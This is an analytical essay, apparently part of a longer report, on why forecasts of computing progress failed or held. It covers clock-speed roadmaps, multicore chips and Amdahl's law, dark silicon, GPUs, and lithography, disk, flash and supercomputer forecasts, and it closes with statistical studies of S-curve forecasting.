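The way the figures changed is better evidence of whether they were forecasts or targets than the labels are. The 2005 edition kept 5.2 GHz for 2005, when the year was nearly over and a target would have been of no use. In 2007 the contributors lowered the clock figures partly because actual clock speeds had slowed. People revise forecasts this way, but they might also drop a target that has become hopeless, so the revision isn't decisive. According to the 2003 ITRS, companies often treated the tables as targets to beat ahead of schedule. If the figures had been only targets of that kind,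 the industry should have beaten them, as it did when it shrank transistors faster than planned in the 1990s, but clock speeds fell far short.

The defense therefore excuses some of the error, mainly in the distant years, where contributors had reason to write down what they needed instead of what they expected. But a reader in 2005 would have found no sign of a stall in the clock figures, whether they read them as needs or as expectations.

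A researcher later asked several industry insiders whether the 2007 revisions showed a failure of prediction or the end of very ambitious targets. Most replies dealt only with the physics. Dennard addressed the question, but said he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts" and that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." He added that Texas Instruments had quit too early.

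His answer suggests why a company might plan for faster chips without believing they were likely. Suppose an equipment maker loses four times as much by failing to prepare for a generation of chips that arrives as by preparing for one that doesn't. Preparing is then the better choice whenever the chance of arrival is above one in five. A roadmap compiled from plans like these could show clock speeds rising for another 15 years even if most contributors privately expected a stall.

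## Where did computing progress go next, and who foresaw it?

After clock speeds stalled, chipmakers put several processors on each chip, changed the materials and shape of the transistor, and moved the most demanding work to graphics processors and other specialized chips. Engineers had proposed all of these before 2005, and some were already on sale. The industry's forecasters predicted these changes much more accurately than they had predicted clock speeds, but they missed the most important use, neural networks.

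### Several slower cores on one chip

In 1989 four Intel engineers forecast that a chip in 2000 would have about 50 million transistors and four processors, or cores, running at 250 MHz. The first Pentium 4, released in 2000, had 42 million transistors but only one core, running at up to 1.5 GHz. Researchers at Stanford University argued for multicore chips in 1996, mainly because large single processors were becoming hard to design and signals took too long to cross them. IBM sold a two-core server chip in 2001, and Intel and AMD brought multicore chips to ordinary computers in 2005.

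Slower cores save power because a slower circuit can work at a lower voltage, and switching power depends on the square of the voltage. The *System Drivers* chapter of the 2003 ITRS roadmap gives the example of replacing one core with two that run at half the frequency and half the voltage. Each uses $(1/2)^2 \times 1/2 = 1/8$ of the original power, so together they do as much work per second as the original core with a quarter of the power.

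By 2005, that example overstated the power savings because leakage left little room to lower the voltage. If halving the frequency lets the voltage drop by only 20%, the pair uses 64% as much power as the single core, and if the voltage can't drop at all, the pair uses just as much.

Simpler cores save power too. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) fitted a curve to the power and speed of the most efficient 45-nanometer cores. On that curve, one core that scores 40 on a standard benchmark uses about 30 watts, while two cores scoring 20 apiece use 19 watts in total.

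Multicore chips did not speed up programs written to run on one core. In a 2008 talk published by USENIX, the Berkeley computer scientist David Patterson described the switch to multicore as "a retreat from even greater challenges" in building faster single processors.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, explained the main limit on parallel computing in 1967. Suppose a fraction $f$ of a program's running time goes to work that many cores can share, and the rest has to run in order on one core. With $N$ cores, the program speeds up by a factor of

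$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/N}$$

If a program runs for 100 seconds on one core and 90% of its work can run in parallel, two cores cut the parallel part from 90 seconds to 45, so the program takes 55 seconds. Ten cores cut that part to 9 seconds, for a total of 19. Adding cores never shortens the other 10 seconds, which are sequential, so the program can never run more than ten times as fast as it does on one core.

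| Parallel share of the program | Speedup on 2 cores | 8 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 7.5 | 39 | 100 |

Designers can raise the limit by mixing core sizes. A hundred small cores run the 90% parallel program 9.2 times as fast as one small core. If the designer replaces ten of them with one large core that is twice as fast, and runs the sequential part on it, the speedup rises to 16.7.

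The formula also assumes that the amount of work stays the same. John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and that the sequential part often hardly grows as the problem does. If the parallel part of the 100-second program becomes 64 times as large, 64 cores still finish in 100 seconds. One core would need 5,770 seconds, so the speedup is almost 58. Amdahl's law therefore limits people who want an existing program to finish sooner much more than people who want to process more data.

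### Dark silicon

Many computer scientists expected core counts to keep growing into the hundreds or thousands, as Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013), in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, recalled. Their 2011 study had asked how much faster programs would run if that happened. It combined three models:

1. A model of transistors estimated how size, speed and power would change through five generations, from 45 nanometers to 8. One version used the 2010 ITRS, and the other used more conservative figures from Shekhar Borkar, an Intel engineer.
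2. A model of cores used data from 152 real processors to find the least power and area that a core of a given speed needs.
3. A model of whole chips extended Amdahl's law to include memory delays and the behavior of 12 parallel programs, which were between 75% and 99.99% parallel.

For each generation, the researchers searched possible designs, adding cores until the chip ran out of area or power or the programs stopped getting much faster. They limited each chip to 125 watts and 111 square millimeters, matching the four cores of a 2008 Intel chip.

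If performance had doubled with every generation, programs would have become 32 times as fast. The best projected average speedup was 7.9 times by 2024 with the ITRS figures, and 3.7 times by 2018 with the conservative figures. A growing part of the chip would be "dark", meaning it had to stay switched off. With the ITRS figures, that part was 21% of the chip at 22 nanometers and more than half at 8 nanometers.

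The power limit and Amdahl's law each caused part of the shortfall. When the researchers made the programs 99% parallel but kept the power limit, most programs sped up only about 15-fold. When they allowed up to 500 watts but didn't change the programs, eight of the 12 programs still sped up no more than tenfold.

The projected speedups look about right for desktop computers. Intel's leading mainstream desktop chip of late 2018 had eight cores, twice as many as in 2008, and single-processor performance had grown about 3.2-fold in between. A program that is 90% parallel would have become about five times as fast, and a perfectly parallel one 6.5 times. This rough estimate, which ignores the time cores lose waiting for one another, is somewhat above the conservative projection and far below 32-fold.

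Some of the ITRS figures behind the 2024 projection were unrealistic, with a 3.06 GHz processor reaching 11.78 GHz by then, and Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues considered them much too optimistic. The share of dark silicon is harder to check because designers rarely leave part of a chip empty. They fill it with memory and with circuits that run only part of the time, or they slow the clock.

The study's warning about the industry was less accurate. It suggested that adding cores might stop being worthwhile within three to five years, and that Moore's law might then end because buyers would have no reason to choose denser chips. In slides on future processors, Hennessy (2020) dates the multicore era from 2005 to 2017, an end three years later than the study's pessimistic case. Server chips kept gaining cores, reaching 192 in 2024, because a server can give each core a different user's request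 and buyers accepted chips that use 500 watts. Nvidia's largest graphics processor grew from 3 billion transistors in 2010 to 80 billion in 2022.

The study contained a hint of this. For ray tracing, which draws images by calculating each ray of light separately, the model's best design for the 8-nanometer generation had 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon.

### New materials and shapes for transistors

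Better transistors made all of these chips possible. Besides the new gate insulator of 2007, Intel began stretching and squeezing the silicon crystal in its 90-nanometer chips, which lets charge move through it more easily. The biggest change was a new shape, the FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate wraps around three of its sides instead of lying on top. Engineers at Hitachi built one in 1989, and Intel began selling processors with FinFETs in 2012. Intel reported that these transistors used less than half the power of its previous ones at the same speed.

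The improvement comes from better control over leakage. In the leakage formula given earlier, a factor of about 1.3 represents how imperfectly the gate moves the energy barrier in a flat transistor. A perfect gate would reduce that factor to 1. Leakage at room temperature would then rise tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the threshold voltage, instead of every 78, so a threshold of 300 millivolts could fall to 230 without extra leakage. Designers can make this gain only once, because a new transistor shape cannot change the energy that heat gives to electrons. A new shape therefore could not restart Dennard scaling.

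### Graphics processors and other specialized chips

A general-purpose core uses much of its energy to fetch instructions, predict which ones will come next and move data. Reading data from a small memory on the chip can take about 200 times as much energy as adding two numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) spreads this overhead over many calculations by applying each instruction to many numbers at once. This suits images, which require the same calculation for millions of points, and neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications and additions in a predictable order.

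Parallel and specialized computers already existed, but they had sold badly while clock speeds were rising. Thinking Machines, nCUBE and other companies built parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s and failed, partly because customers could wait for a faster ordinary processor instead. Intel introduced a specialized chip for neural networks in 1989. Such designs became competitive when clock speeds stalled, because customers could no longer count on faster ordinary processors.

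In 2006 Nvidia released a graphics processor with 128 small cores that programmers could use for other calculations. Six years later, researchers at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia cards made for games to train AlexNet, a neural network that won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2015 Google introduced a more specialized chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which performs 65,536 multiplications and additions in each clock cycle, using 8-bit numbers. On six of Google's common neural network tasks, the TPU was on average 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor, and it did more than 80 times as much work per unit of energy.

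These chips do little to speed up programs that branch often and unpredictably or access memory in an irregular order, and developers have to rewrite software to use them.

### Growth rates, and who lost

Hennessy and Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on computer design, have tracked single-processor performance on a standard set of programs. The table compares the growth rates they found with those of Nvidia's main data-center GPUs, from the P100 of 2016 to the H100 of 2022. The GPU rates are based on Nvidia's figures for maximum arithmetic speed, which real programs do not reach.

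| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Single-processor performance | 1986–2003 | 52% |
| Single-processor performance | 2003–2011 | 23% |
| Single-processor performance | 2011–2015 | 12% |
| Single-processor performance | 2015–2018 | 3.5% |
| GPU, 32-bit arithmetic | 2016–2022 | 36% |
| GPU, 16-bit arithmetic for neural networks | 2016–2022 | 90% |
| GPU, 16-bit arithmetic per watt | 2016–2022 | 65% |

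Most of the GPU gains came from specialization. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained how one GPU had become a thousand times faster at running neural networks in about ten years. He credited a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to instructions that each trigger more arithmetic, 2 to skipping zeros and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. Shorter formats can't deliver another factor of 16, because some numbers already use 8 bits or fewer.

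The stall hurt programs whose steps have to run in order. From 2003 to 2018 they became about nine times as fast, whereas growth of 52% a year would have made them more than 500 times as fast. Before the stall, a programmer with a slow program could wait two years for new hardware. Afterwards, the programmer usually had to accept the program's speed or rewrite it for several cores, which is difficult and causes new kinds of errors. Some methods fell out of use as a result. Recurrent neural networks, for example, read text one token at a time even in training. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, and it largely replaced recurrent networks.

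### Who foresaw the successors?

The 2001 ITRS predicted multicore processors. Kahng's slides note that several cores can run at lower frequency and voltage, that designers can reuse one core many times, and that a chip with a faulty core may still be usable. But the roadmap treated extra cores as an addition to faster clocks.

The 2003 edition projected that the number of cores would double with each generation, beginning at 130 nanometers, and the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) repeated this. Neither chapter gives a starting number in that passage, but if a chip had two cores at 130 nanometers, it would have 64 at 22 nanometers, which both editions expected in 2016.

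*The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, a 2006 report by Patterson and colleagues at Berkeley, called for thousands of simple cores per chip. It warned that the industry's plan to double the number of conventional cores would probably bring diminishing returns at 16 and 32 cores. It also estimated that single-processor performance "may now take 5 years" to double, up from 18 months.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
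|---|---|---|
| Processors will have several cores | 2001 | In ordinary computers from 2005 |
| Cores will double each generation, to about 64 in 2016 | 2003 and 2005 | 24 in Intel's largest mainstream server chip of 2016 |
| Conventional multicore chips will bring diminishing returns at 16 to 32 cores | 2006 | Leading desktop chips still had 16 to 24 cores in 2024; servers had far more |
| Single-processor performance will double in about 5 years | 2006 | Doubled about every 5.2 years from 2006 to 2018 |
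| Fast processors will need a new gate insulator in 2007 or later | 2001 | Introduced in 2007 |
| FinFETs or other new shapes may come into use from 2007 | 2001 | Introduced in 2012 |

The Berkeley estimate of single-processor growth is the most impressive of these, although growth had already been slower for about three years when it was made. By 2011 manufacturers agreed. The National Research Council concluded from their public plans and from private conversations that single-processor performance had entered "a new era of modest improvement".

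Whether chips reached thousands of cores depends on what counts as a core. Nvidia counts 16,896 cores in its H100, but each of these is closer to an arithmetic unit than a complete processor, and the chip groups them into 132 larger blocks. The same problem affects another forecast in the 2005 ITRS, that the number of specialized processing engines in a mobile chip would rise from 16 in 2005 to 878 in 2020. Apple's main phone chip of 2020 had 26 cores by the company's own count, including 16 for neural networks, and each of those contains many arithmetic units.

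The forecasters also predicted specialization. Both ITRS chapters note that circuits built for one function can be up to 10,000 times as power-efficient as general-purpose processors, and predict that "helper engines" for graphics, encryption, networking and signal processing will compete with ordinary cores for space. In 2007, Berkeley Lab's *Confronting Parallelism* pointed to Nvidia's 128-core graphics chip as a sign that mainstream processors were moving toward many simple cores.

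None of these forecasts singled out neural networks as the main future use of parallel chips. The closest ones described tasks that neural networks later took over. Kahng's slides list voice recognition and real-time interpretation as future uses of handheld devices, and the Berkeley group surveyed machine learning as one field among several. As late as 2011, the year before AlexNet appeared, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote that few applications could efficiently use 100 cores, even in emerging fields such as recognition.

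The 2003 chapter compares seven product markets, from portable devices to cars, so Kyu overstates the case in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* by arguing that the roadmaps' main weakness was that they ignored markets. But all seven markets already existed, and the forecasters asked what chips each would need. An engineer could work out from physics that parallel, specialized chips would be efficient. Predicting that neural networks would become so useful required knowledge of a different field, and in 2005 few people in that field expected it either.

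The industry ended the ITRS after its 2015 edition and replaced it with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which covers whole computer systems as well as their components. The new roadmap's first report came out in 2017, two years after Google began running neural networks on its own chips.

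## What happened when other technologies neared their limits?

The chip roadmap's main error was to expect an old trend to continue. Engineers have also made the opposite error, predicting the end of a technology that went on improving for decades. The best-documented example is the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Hard disks, flash memory and supercomputers are three more cases in which people recorded a forecast before they knew the outcome.

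### Optical lithography

To print a circuit, a chipmaker coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist and projects light onto it through a mask that carries the pattern. The width of the smallest line the machine can print is

$$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in) and $k_1$ is a factor that depends on the lens, the resist and how well the factory controls the process.

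*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson 1994; journal article 1995) compared successive forecasts of optical lithography's limit with what the machines later achieved. In the late 1970s, experts took $k_1$ to be 1.0, the shortest usable wavelength to be about 240 nanometers and the largest usable numerical aperture to be 0.167. That put the smallest possible feature at 240/0.167, or about 1,440 nanometers. The experts expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over before 1990.

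The aperture figure depended heavily on what chipmakers wanted. A wide cone of light stays in focus over only a short distance, about $0.5\lambda/NA^2$. Chipmakers insisted on a depth of focus three times the line width, or $3\lambda/NA$, to leave room for error. Setting the two distances equal gives an aperture of 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

Over the next decade chipmakers learned to focus more precisely and accepted a depth of focus about equal to the line width, which by the same algebra allows an aperture of 0.5. Nikon and Canon entered the market with much better lenses, and improved resists and process control brought $k_1$ down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 the experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 200 nanometers. They expected a replacement within three or four years, much as they had since 1977.

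The proposed successors had to catch up with a technology that kept improving. The first X-ray machines were supposed to print lines of 1,000 to 1,500 nanometers, but by 1994 an X-ray machine had to print lines of about 100 nanometers to be worth buying. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on the method. SemiWiki attributes the X-ray effort mainly to a false belief that light could not print anything below 250 nanometers.

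According to Pease, an engineer who reviewed these programs, electron beams drew lines under 100 nanometers wide in 1960 and a 10-nanometer feature in 1963. Their weakness was speed rather than resolution. A beam draws a pattern bit by bit, whereas light prints a large area at once, and factories need to finish many wafers an hour. Pease concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better to displace an established one.

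The 2001 ITRS also projected a move away from conventional optical lithography. According to Kahng's slides, it expected chipmakers to use 193- or 157-nanometer light in 2004. The options for 2007 were 157-nanometer light, extreme ultraviolet light (EUV, about 13.5 nanometers), electron beams and a few others, and for 2010 the slides list no conventional optical method. An earlier roadmap, which Resor describes, had put the "death of optical lithography" at 100-nanometer features, and the industry soon abandoned that plan too.

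The 157-nanometer machines never reached mass production. They needed lenses of calcium fluoride, and the 2001 slides already list the crystal's yield, cost and quality as a challenge. Intel dropped the technology from its plans in May 2003. By then Burn Lin, an engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, was promoting a simpler idea, which was to keep the 193-nanometer lasers and fill the gap between lens and wafer with water. Light has a shorter wavelength in water, in this case 193/1.44 = 134 nanometers, which is less than 157. Water also allows a larger aperture. In air it cannot exceed 1, but machines that used water reached 1.35 in 2007. With $k_1$ at 0.27, the smallest line is

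$$0.27 \times \frac{193}{1.35} \approx 39 \text{ nanometers}$$

The 2001 slides do not list immersion as an option, although microscope makers had used the same technique with oil since the 19th century. Immersion succeeded quickly because factories could keep their lasers and much of their other equipment. Chipmakers then went below 39 nanometers by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, and made the 14-nanometer generation of 2014 this way.

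EUV entered mass production at Samsung in 2018 and at TSMC in 2019, about 11 years after the first date on the 2001 slides. Glass and air absorb EUV, so the machine needs mirrors and a vacuum. It makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser, and until about 2017 the light was too weak to print wafers at a profitable speed. Factories still use 193-nanometer light for the less demanding layers.

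The limit of the late 1970s was therefore too high by a factor of 37, and the 1994 limit by a factor of five, even counting only single exposures. The experts' mistake was to assume that the lenses, resists and customers of their own time would not change. The formula was right throughout, and $k_1$ cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure, so this kind of lithography does have a limit. Henderson goes a little too far in concluding that it is misleading to derive a technology's limits from its internal structure and the laws of physics.

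### Hard disks

A hard disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. Each patch needs many grains for a clean signal, so fitting more bits into a square inch requires smaller grains. Heat constantly disturbs them, and sooner or later a grain's magnetization flips. The average time before that happens is

$$t = t_0 \, e^{KV/(k_B T)}$$

where $V$ is the grain's volume, $K$ is the energy per unit of volume that holds the magnetization in place, $k_B T$ is the thermal energy and $t_0$ is about a nanosecond. Semiconductor Digest gives the usual requirement as $KV$ of more than 55 times the thermal energy.

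An isolated grain with a ratio of 55 keeps its magnetization for about 24 million years. If the grain shrinks by 10% in every direction, its volume falls by 27%, the ratio drops to 40, and it keeps its magnetization for only about eight years. Designers want the large margin because some grains are smaller than average and the fields of neighboring bits help them flip. A material with a higher $K$ would make small grains stable, but the write head's field might then be too weak to magnetize them.

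*Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities* (Charap, Lu and He, 1997) simulated this trade-off for longitudinal recording, in which the magnetization lies flat along the track. It projected an upper bound of about 36 gigabits per square inch with the write heads then available, while other predictions went up to 100. Manufacturers passed 36 within a few years, partly by coupling two magnetic layers so that they stabilized each other, and longitudinal drives ended up at roughly 100. *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009), a slide deck from the disk maker Seagate, marks the 1997 limit as "broken".

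The industry had a successor ready, perpendicular recording. Its magnetization points up and down, so a grain can be narrow and still have enough volume, and a soft magnetic layer under the grains strengthens the writing field. The Japanese engineer Shun-ichi Iwasaki had proposed the method in the 1970s, and Toshiba sold the first drive that used it in 2005. Anderson expected perpendicular recording to reach 500 to 1,000 gigabits per square inch. His forecast of the limit was fairly good, since the densest disks on sale in about 2016 held 1,300, according to CIO's *Flash memory's density surpasses hard drives for first time*.

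Forecasts of how fast density would grow were much worse. Anderson projected that desktop drives would hold 2,670 gigabytes per disk in 2013, but they held about 1,000. According to CDRinfo's *Hard Drive Densities To Double by 2016*, the research firm IHS iSuppli expected density to grow 19% a year, rather than the 40% that Seagate had used. Its forecast of 1,800 gigabits per square inch for 2016 was still about 40% too high.

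The best-known forecast is in *After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009). Mark Kryder, who had been Seagate's chief technology officer, and Kim examined whether any of 13 new kinds of memory could replace hard disks by 2020. As a baseline, they assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year. A 2.5-inch drive with two disks would then hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40.

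Two-disk drives of that size held 2 terabytes in 2020, so the forecast was 20 times too high. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, gives the forecast as 14 terabytes, not 40, which would still have been seven times too high. The largest widely sold drives of mid-2020, which were physically larger and had nine disks, held 18 terabytes, according to *After A Decade, HAMR Is Still Nearly Here* (2020). The price forecast was further off. Kryder and Kim's figures imply $1 per terabyte, while *Storage Media Update* (2020) puts the actual price at about $27.

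The 40% assumption was hard to defend without a new recording method, because perpendicular recording was expected to reach its limit at about 1,000 gigabits per square inch. Seagate was counting on heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a laser in the write head heats a spot on the disk for about a nanosecond. While the spot is hot, the head can magnetize a material that is too stable to write at room temperature, and the bit becomes stable again as it cools. This gets around the trade-off that Charap and colleagues had analyzed.

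*Storage Roundup* (2025) lists the dates Seagate announced for HAMR. The company first demonstrated the technology in 2002. In 2008 it expected HAMR to start replacing perpendicular recording in 2009. After another demonstration it promised products in 2014, and in 2018 it promised them for 2020. Each new forecast put the launch a year or two away. Select customers received early drives, but general release did not begin until about December 2024, 15 years later than the company had forecast in 2008.

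Its rival Western Digital abandoned HAMR in favor of microwaves and expected a first product in 2019. In 2020 it instead shipped a conventional head with an extra electric current to steady the writing field. Manufacturers managed with such adjustments, and Storage Media Update found that the cost per byte kept falling even though bits had hardly shrunk for about four years.

HAMR is now a commercial success. Seagate (2026) announced in March that it was shipping HAMR drives in volume to two large cloud companies, with capacities of up to 44 terabytes. By July, HAMR made up 40% of Seagate's shipments of high-capacity data-center drives, according to 华商网's report on the company's earnings call, *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026), and 50-terabyte drives were due to ship in 2028. In its 2018 roadmap, Seagate had promised 48 terabytes in 2023.

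### Flash memory

Flash memory, which phones and solid-state drives use, stores data as electric charge trapped in cells on a chip. Until about 2013, manufacturers increased capacity mainly by shrinking the cells. By then a cell held so few electrons that losing a handful could change the stored value, and neighboring cells interfered with one another.

Kryder and Kim expected technical limits to stop flash memory from scaling further before 2020. They also thought lithography would restrict most of the alternatives, because no one could print cells smaller than the lithography projected in the ITRS, the semiconductor industry's roadmap, would allow. The two alternatives they considered most promising were phase-change memory, which stores data by melting and cooling a special glass, and a type of memory that uses electron spin to switch tiny magnets.

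Predictions that flat flash memory cells would stop shrinking were right. At an industry conference, Grochowski (2012) presented a roadmap that continued down to 12 nanometers, but manufacturers stopped at about 14 to 16. Flash capacity kept growing because manufacturers began stacking cells. Toshiba had described a practical way to do this in 2007, and Samsung started mass production in August 2013 with 24 layers.

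Stacking removed the dependence on lithography. The manufacturer deposits all the layers, then etches holes through the whole stack and forms a cell wherever a hole crosses a layer. One printing step therefore defines cells in every layer, which keeps the cost of an extra layer low. The cells can also be larger. If a stacked cell covers 20 times the area of a flat one, 20 layers hold as many cells as the flat chip, and 176 layers hold 8.8 times as many in the same area.

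| Year | Layers in mass-produced flash |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 24 |
| 2015 | 48 |
| 2019 | 128 |
| 2020 | 176 |
| 2022 | 232 |
| 2024 | 321 |

The number of layers in 3D NAND flash memory rose by about 33% a year from 2013 to 2020 and by about 16% a year from 2020 to 2024. More layers require deeper holes, which are harder to etch straight, so this kind of scaling also seems to be slowing.

Neither of Kryder and Kim's favorites replaced flash. In 2017 Intel began selling a memory widely thought to be a phase-change type, but it announced in 2022 that it was ending the business. Spin-based memory has remained a niche product. Kryder and Kim's main conclusion, that hard disks would still be the cheapest storage in 2020, was correct. They overestimated disks by a factor of 20 and underestimated flash, but disks stayed cheaper because the price gap had been so wide. Flash cost nearly ten times as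 much per gigabyte as disk in 2009 and about three times as much in 2020.

The Register (2014) describes an earlier *Scientific American* article that predicted tiny hard drives would replace flash in phones and cameras. Instead, flash replaced the tiny hard drives.

### Supercomputers

In 2008 a group led by Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, published a study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, of what it would take to build an exascale computer by 2015 that used no more than 20 megawatts. An exascale computer performs $10^{18}$ calculations a second. The fastest machine then, Roadrunner, had just reached a thousandth of that speed using 2.3 megawatts. At the same efficiency, an exascale computer would have needed about 2,300 megawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors.

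The group concluded that existing technology trends would not reach the goal in time. It then sketched the best machine it thought engineers could build with chips from about 2015. The design had 166 million simple cores, each with four arithmetic units and running at only 1.5 GHz, and would have used 68 megawatts, more than three times the power limit. Most of the difficulty came from the energy needed to move data.

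Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine to pass the exascale mark on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. In May 2022 it performed $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ calculations a second on 21.1 megawatts, or 19 megawatts for each $10^{18}$. So engineers met the power target almost exactly, but seven years late. Two Chinese machines reportedly reached the same speed in 2021, but their operators did not submit results to the list.

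The date was DARPA's goal, and the study said the industry was not on course to meet it, so the delay partly supports the study's assessment. Meeting the goal would have required efficiency to almost double every year from 2008 to 2015, but it rose by about 41% a year from Roadrunner to Frontier. Extrapolating from past progress would have given a more accurate date than the goal. Supercomputers had taken about 11 years to go from $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ calculations a second, and at the same pace they would have achieved the next thousandfold increase in 2019.

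Kogge's group also foresaw what kind of machine would succeed. Frontier gets nearly all its speed from 37,632 graphics processors, which together contain about 530 million small arithmetic units. The group had called for about 660 million. It had designed a special chip for the purpose, but Frontier's builders adapted a type of processor that already had a large commercial market.

Even some later machines were less efficient than Frontier. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, reached exascale in 2024 and used almost 39 megawatts. The speeds also come from a test that suits these computers well. On another standard test, which requires moving far more data for each calculation, Frontier reaches a little over 1% of its headline speed.

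### Why some forecasts were too high and others too low

Most forecasts that underestimated a technology came from calculating a limit. Experts used a sound formula but assumed the lenses, write heads or flat cells of their time, and other engineers then changed one of those inputs. Most overestimates came from extending a growth rate, as in the roadmap's forecast for clock speeds and Kryder and Kim's for disks. It therefore helps to judge a claimed limit by listing its inputs and asking which ones anyone could change. Chipmakers could not change the thermal voltage that causes leakage in transistors, and the limit on clock speeds held. Disk makers could not change the thermal energy either, but they could change the material, and a laser eventually made a more stable one usable.

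The successors also differ in how much existing equipment they could use. Immersion lithography, perpendicular recording and stacked flash kept many of the old tools and materials, and each entered mass production within about six years of a practical proposal or a working prototype that the industry took up. EUV needed a new light source, mirrors, masks and resists, and HAMR needed new heads and disks. Both arrived more than ten years late. In the meantime, customers paid for improvements to the older methods, which kept them in use longer. The 157-nanometer machines are an exception, because they looked like a modest step from 193 nanometers but failed because of a single material.

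All three kinds of outcome can occur in one industry, as they did in lithography. Engineers extended an old method far past its supposed limit, an unplanned variant of it beat the planned next step, and the long-term successor, EUV, eventually succeeded. A prediction in 2001 that EUV would succeed would have taken 17 years to come true.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s: optical lithography stops at 1,440 nm; X-rays or electron beams replace it before 1990 | Old method extended to about 39 nm in a single exposure | Limit 37 times too high; successor almost 30 years late, and a different one |
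| 2001: 157 nm light by 2004–2007, with EUV possible from 2007 | 193 nm light through water won; EUV arrived in 2018 | 157 nm never used in mass production; EUV 11 years late |
| 1997: longitudinal disk recording stops at 36 gigabits per square inch | Reached roughly 100, then perpendicular recording took over | About 3 times too low |
| 2008: HAMR starts replacing perpendicular recording in 2009 | General release began in about December 2024 | 15 years late |
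| 2009: two-disk 2.5-inch drive holds 40 terabytes in 2020 | 2 terabytes | 20 times too high |
| 2009: flash stops scaling before 2020 | Flat cells stopped shrinking; stacked cells carried on from 2013 | Right about the cells, wrong about flash |
| 2008: goal of an exascale computer on 20 megawatts by 2015 | Frontier in 2022, on 21 megawatts | 7 years late; power within about 5% |
| 2003: processor clocks reach 39.7 GHz in 2016 | 5.5 GHz; multicore chips and graphics processors carried progress on | 7 times too high |

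## What do statistical studies say about forecasting a slowdown?

Most of the forecasts described so far are famous, and people tend to remember forecasts that went badly wrong, so these cases show how forecasters fail but not how often. Several researchers have collected larger samples, in which most trends held up well enough that extending them was a hard method to beat. Researchers can also use these samples to estimate how long it takes to distinguish a real slowdown from ordinary variation. The estimates range from about a year to several decades.

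### S-curves

The best-known theory of slowdowns is the S-curve. A technology improves slowly while engineers solve the first problems, quickly once it attracts money and researchers, and slowly again as it nears a limit or companies invest elsewhere. The consultant Richard Foster popularized the idea in a 1986 book. The simplest version is the logistic curve,

$$P(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

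where $P$ is performance, $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the early growth rate and $t_0$ is the date when performance reaches half the ceiling.

Even if technologies followed this curve, a forecaster would struggle to calculate the ceiling from early data, because the early part of the curve hardly depends on it. Suppose two technologies start at a performance of 1 with $k = 0.3$ per year, and one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. They reach 4.3 and 4.5 after five years, 17 and 20 after ten years, and 80 and 288 after 20 years. If performance varies by 15% from year to year, the forecaster can't distinguish the two for most of the first decade.

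Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested the S-curve theory in 1992 on the history of disk drives and found that the curves flattened at different points for different companies. IBM moved early from ferrite recording heads to newer thin-film heads, while Fujitsu and Hitachi kept improving ferrite heads and got much higher recording densities from them. Christensen concluded that forecasting a technology's maturity can itself slow progress, because a company that expects a limit stops paying for improvements. Companies that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that switched later. He did not count how many technologies fit an S-curve, so his study is better evidence of why curves flatten than of how often they do.

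In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that a single S-curve did not describe their progress. Performance stayed flat for years and then jumped. Sood and Tellis also objected that some definitions of the S-curve were circular. If a technology speeds up again after a flat stretch, a defender of the theory can always say that a new technology has begun its own curve.

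In a follow-up, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested prediction directly on 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. They fitted each model to all but the last five years of data and compared its forecasts with what happened. The table shows the median error for the models that used only past performance. Errors are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.24 means a forecast is off by about 27%.

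| Forecast | Median error over five years |
|---|---|
| Steps separated by waits | 0.20 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 |
| Bass S-curve | 0.28 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 |

Forecasting no change did better than all three S-curves. The researchers' own model did best, and adding information such as a technology's age and the number of competitors improved it further. When every model included that information, theirs was best or tied for best for ten of the 25 technologies, and the logistic curve was for five. No model was accurate for light-emitting diodes, where even the best was off by a factor of three.

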